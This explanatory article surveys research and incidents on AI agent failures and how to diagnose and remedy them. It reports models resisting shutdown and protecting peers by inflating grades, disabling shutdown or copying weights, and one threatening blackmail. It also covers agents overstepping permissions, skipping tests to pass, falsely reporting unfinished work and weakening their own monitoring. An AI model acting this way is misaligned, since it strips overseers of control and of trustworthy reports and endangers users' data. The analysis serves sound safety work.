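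Critics also said the original warning was clear enough. Hardly any students would hide a pen after a teacher told them to take a maths quiz but to let go of their pens if someone came to collect them. DeepMind's researchers thought an escape room was a better comparison. A player who hears that picking up a key will end the game might reasonably suspect the announcement is part of the puzzle.

Gemini's reasoning is consistent with the escape-room interpretation, but that doesn't mean the wording alone was to blame. A competent human assistant would probably have let the computer shut down. If a model mistakes a plain warning for a puzzle, the fault lies at least partly in how it interprets its situation, even if it has no harmful intent.

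A related experiment shows how hard it can be to tell clarification from suppression. Thorstad describes an Anthropic test scenario in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* reran such scenarios on five newer models. Repeated warnings not to harm people did little, while an explicit ranking of goals worked better the more specific it became. The paper interprets these results as support for the ambiguity explanation.

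However, misconduct by the worst model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, dropped substantially only when the ranking also included an instruction not to rationalise. That instruction seems to suppress a habit of reasoning, and it doesn't resolve any conflict between the other instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved, even with the original prompts, so newer models may have less need for either the ranking or the added instruction.

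### Protecting another model

DeepMind published more evidence for its side in March 2026. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that DeepMind's researchers traced earlier cases of models scheming to avoid shutdown largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. The risk dropped almost to nothing without such language, which businesses hardly ever use.

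Weeks later, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reported resistance without any such language. The researchers gave eight models jobs such as grading another AI model or managing the server that stored it. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, but all eight sometimes did. They inflated grades, changed settings to disable the shutdown, or copied the other model to a different server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model before. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the job, calling the shutdown unethical.

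These results are harder to explain as overzealous pursuit of a task. The models Palisade tested interfered with shutdown to finish their work, whereas a model that inflates a grade undermines the work it was asked to do.

The models' reasoning also differed from Gemini's confusion in the maths experiment. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, analyses the reasoning of two of Moonshot's Kimi models. In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it recognised the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. Another language model sorted the transcripts, so the percentage is approximate. Still, recognising the conflict brings these cases closer to the working definition of an alignment problem.

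The replication confirmed that models did more to protect a peer they had worked well with, although its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also replaced the AI peer with a human employee facing dismissal, and the four models tested protected the human about as much as they had the AI peer. Special loyalty to other AI systems is therefore unlikely to explain the behavior. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team didn't know why the models behaved this way. Possible explanations include role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm learned from safety training.

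The setting may also have encouraged the behaviour. The models read a record of their past work with the peer, in some cases with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, which gave them a reason to protect it. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), Gerson and Aditya warn that such cues make it hard to tell a model's own motives from a response to the setting. These cues can't fully explain the behaviour, because the models also protected peers with poor records, though less often.

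Knowing about a peer also changed how models treated their own shutdown. In a separate experiment, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports that Gemini 3 Flash's self-preservation rate rose from 2% without a peer to 83% with one, and GPT-4o's from 1% to 43%. The low rates without a peer fit DeepMind's view that these models have no strong general drive to survive, but the increases show that a reassuring result in one setting may not hold in another.

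### What each side has established

DeepMind has shown that three models in one setting stopped resisting shutdown when they had clear priorities and knew how to comply. For those models, the failure meets the working definition of an interface problem and can be explained without assuming a survival drive. Gerson and Aditya, whose advisers included the researchers who wrote DeepMind's reply, turn this into a general test: if clarifying the priorities eliminates a behaviour, ambiguity probably caused it. The critics' objection also applies to that test.

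Palisade has shown that clearer wording doesn't work reliably across models, or even across positions in the prompt. Thorstad rightly points out that Palisade studied a single harmless task and that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. But the point about Grok 4 holds only when the instruction is in the user's message, and developers often have to rely on the system prompt. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* acknowledges that current behavioural research mostly proves that a model can do something under certain conditions, and reveals less about when and why it does so.

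It is still unclear whether Grok 4 understood what its user wanted when it resisted. Palisade asked some models to repeat their instructions after a run, and a few correctly copied the line about allowing the shutdown, then reported doing the opposite. They could read the instruction, but this doesn't show how they had weighed it during the run. A better experiment would change what the user appears to want without giving the model a stronger order, as Aditya and Gerson did with R1's arithmetic test. For example, a note could say that the user no longer needs the answers. A model that was unsure of its user's priorities should stop resisting, while one with a strong drive to finish tasks might keep resisting.

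## Sorting recorded failures and choosing the remedy

An analyst investigating a real failure rarely has time to run every test before deciding what to change, and the record usually lacks detail. The analyst can still work out which causes fit the record, which test would distinguish them, and whether to change the instruction, the interface, the agent's permissions or the model's training.

### The job with the closest name

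The user who said "Cancel my job" didn't say which job, and the agent tried to delete the one with the most similar name. Guessing is common when requests are vague. In Ji and colleagues' maintenance tasks, agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and the product. These rates don't show whether the agent that tried to delete the job realised it was guessing.

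To find out, an analyst could set up a test cluster with two similarly named jobs and add a line to the request: "If more than one job could match, ask me." If the agent's reasoning shows that it noticed both jobs but it still deletes one without asking, the failure is an alignment problem. If it now asks, the original request contributed to the failure, although most human assistants would have asked without being told.

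Changing the permissions so that the agent can cancel only its user's jobs is a better first step than asking users to give the job number every time, because they would have to look it up. The change protects colleagues' jobs whatever led the agent to choose the wrong one. It doesn't help when the user owns both jobs, so the interface should also show the chosen job's name and running time before the agent cancels it.

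### An administrator's role for reading bills

In another incident, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a cloud role that grants full administrative control. Anthropic's automated check blocked the attempt. The user had already stated the limit, so clearer wording probably wouldn't have helped much. Claude may not have known what the role allowed, may not have found a narrower one, or may have picked this one because it was sure to work.

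In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents choose more powerful tools than they need. Each of their 544 scenarios offered three limited tools and three powerful ones, and any of them could do the job. Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in under 10%.

Part of the problem is that agents may not see how powerful a tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran these scenarios with a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10". The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, about half. Labels giving an irrelevant response time didn't help. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful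 tool until the agent had tried all the limited ones. Combining these labels with an instruction to use the least power necessary worked better. In the best result, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

A similar test would suit the billing case. The analyst would make sure that a working read-only role existed and show Claude what each role allowed. If Claude then chose the read-only role, it had lacked information before, but if it still chose the administrator's role, the fault would lie mainly in the model. The comparison with these experiments is loose, because their agents used powerful tools themselves, whereas Claude was about to give that kind of power to somebody else.

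The safest immediate remedy is an account that can't grant administrative roles. Training can also help, but it has to target the unnecessary use of powerful tools. Yang, Bu and colleagues found that training a small model to refuse harmful requests made it refuse far more of them, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice reduced the rate for another small model, Qwen3-8B, from 64.9% to 27.0%.

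### A public copy of an internal report

In a third incident, a report failed to upload to an internal drive. Claude then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for instructions. It is unclear from the account whether anyone had told Claude that the report was confidential.

The failed upload triggered this, and obstacles in general seem to make agents less careful. In the experiment on tool choice, GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios. It switched to one after trying a single limited tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. The limited tools had failed only temporarily, so retrying them would have worked.

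Repairing the drive would stop the agent from publishing the report, but it wouldn't explain why the agent did so. A more useful test would keep the upload failing and tell the agent that the report was internal and the site was public. If the agent no longer tried to publish, it had probably lacked one of those facts. If it still tried, this would be an alignment problem. Even if the agent had lacked a fact, it would share the blame, because a new employee who couldn't reach the company drive would be unlikely to post the report on the open internet.

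Users can't be expected to list every website where a report doesn't belong, so Anthropic has changed the permissions instead. Its permission check now tests whether the destination of certain uploads is public, private or trusted, and is designed never to approve sending confidential data outside. A user who wants to send such data has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

### Tests that passed because nobody ran them

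A Reddit user whose complaint appears in *Babysitting AI Agents* asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. The user had named a measure of success, passing tests, but presumably wanted working code. But few programmers would misunderstand the request, so its wording doesn't fully explain the failure.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tried several remedies for this kind of cheating. They altered tests to contradict the written description of the program and told agents to follow the description, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

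On short problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of runs with a loose prompt. A stricter prompt that told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong reduced this to 1%. On larger software projects, a similar change reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%. An analyst who tested only the short problems might have called the cheating an interface problem and considered it solved.

On the larger projects, letting agents hand a faulty task back to a person also cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Making the test files in those projects read-only worked well for Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them, but other models could still write code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary problems.

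To settle the cause in the Reddit case, the user can ask the agent to repair the code without changing or skipping any tests, and to stop if it can't. If the agent still cheats, that would suggest the problem lies in the model. Either way, the user should keep that wording and make the tests read-only. Neither change removes the model's tendency to pursue the score, which training has to address.

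### The fifteenth file

Another Reddit user found that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files but reported that it had. The file defined a new function that the program never called. The unfinished work and the false report are separate failures and may have different causes. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes another such combination, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. Agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one falsely denied having done so.

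False reports are common in everyday coding. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. When users challenged such claims in other sessions, they needed an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out the problem.

Asking for an honest report doesn't seem to be enough. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* had twelve models review sets of files and describe the scope of their review. The models left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete work. The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so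 these rates are probably higher than for ordinary work.

They suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but they didn't test this. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model, and says it reduced them by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change but were still misleading about 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

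The analyst should first check whether the log shows an edit to the fifteenth file. If the log shows no edit, the agent had evidence against its own claim. If there was an edit, the agent may have made an honest coding mistake. The analyst could then restart the agent from just before it wrote the report and ask it to list anything unfinished. If the agent names the file, it could have reported the gap the first time.

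In the meantime, the user needs better evidence. A list of changed files from the surrounding software would show whether the agent never touched a file. It wouldn't reveal a function that nothing calls, but a test of the finished program might. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* also describes a detector that compares each claim with the log. It scored about 93% on a measure that penalises both missed reports and false alarms. The same model scored about 80% when given only a one-line request to find false claims.

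### Causes and remedies side by side

| Failure | Causes that fit the record | Test that would help decide | What to change first | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to cancel the job with the closest name | Vague request; a model that guesses | Tell it to ask if several jobs match | Permissions: only the user's own jobs | It may cancel the user's other jobs |
| Reached for full control when asked for read-only access | Unclear roles; a preference for whatever will work | Show what each role allows | Permissions: no granting of administrative roles | It may choose too much access among the permitted roles |
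| Tried to publish a report after an upload failed | Unstated confidentiality; a habit of working around obstacles | Say that the report is internal and the site public, and keep the upload failing | Permissions: no public destinations | It may find another workaround |
| Skipped failing tests | A request that names the score; a model that pursues the score | Forbid skipping and let it stop | Instruction, plus read-only tests | It may write code that recognises the tests |
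| Reported an unfinished file as updated | A missed step; training that may reward looking finished | Check the log, then ask what is unfinished | Interface: evidence from outside the agent | It may make claims that the evidence doesn't cover |

Each row lists two causes because changing either could reduce the failure. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this experimentally. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the prompt didn't state what the agent was allowed to do, and in none when it did.

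The instruction clearly mattered, but so did the product and the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. Products that let agents proceed without asking generally had higher rates than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Within a single product, switching models changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. A tally that assigns each failure a single cause would therefore be misleading, because it treats the causes as separate.

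### Containing a failure and removing its cause

Three rows of the table list permissions first, although a lack of permissions didn't cause the agent to attempt any of those actions. Anthropic's check works the same way whatever the cause, so it is useful when the cause is unknown, but a successful block provides little evidence about why the agent acted.

Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in 2% of sessions and a check misses 17% of those attempts. Harm then occurs in 0.34% of sessions. If a developer puts the same model into a product without the check, the rate returns to 2%. Training that halves the attempts would reduce the rate to 1% without the check and 0.17% with it, assuming the check still misses the same share. (The 2% is invented. The 17% is the miss rate that Anthropic found in its small test on real overeager actions.)

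Evidence from everyday use also suggests that containment helps. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

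The number of blocks is a poor guide to whether the model is improving. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the check is useful. But in Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 actions would have about a 10% chance of a false block even if all of them were harmless. To learn whether training has helped, a developer would have to count how often agents try to overstep in a safe test environment with the check turned off.

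The remedy can also be applied somewhere other than where the failure started. The stricter prompt nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating on short problems without retraining the model. Developers can also train a model to cope with vague requests, even though the vagueness comes from users.

### Blaming the user or the model

Almost any failure can look like the user's fault afterwards, because somebody can point to words that would have prevented it, such as a job number or "don't publish this". If a company looks no further, it may teach its customers to write longer prompts while the model keeps making the same mistakes with everyone who hasn't learned to.

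Often the user had already given the necessary instruction. Tang and colleagues attributed 73.68% of the episodes in which agents broke an explicit constraint to agents not following an instruction they had clearly received. Users tend to deal with such failures themselves. One participant in *Babysitting AI Agents* discarded an agent's changes, redid the work by hand and began writing explicit limits into later requests, yet rated the failure as only slightly serious.

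Blaming the model too readily can lead a company to choose the wrong remedy. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a developer who wanted numbered pages asked for "pagination" and got a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. The agent's reading was plausible, and a quick preview might have cleared up the misunderstanding. A company that treats every such case as misalignment could end up training agents to ask about everything instead of adding a preview.

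It can also lead to safeguards that override the user. Anthropic tried a version of its check that received the agent's actions but not the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Either mistake could substantially change the results, because Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of many episodes in the logs. Blaming users for all of those episodes would raise the share of underspecified instructions from about 15% to 42%, while blaming the model for them would raise the share of failures to follow instructions from about 36% to 63%.

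If a company has to act before it knows the cause, making the agent ask before serious actions is usually safer. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, people rated needless questions 1.93 out of 5 for severity, less than half the rating for bypassed security controls. The company should also record the remedy separately from the cause. If the entry is "fixed: permissions problem" rather than "public uploads blocked, cause unknown", the people who train the model won't know that they still have something to investigate.
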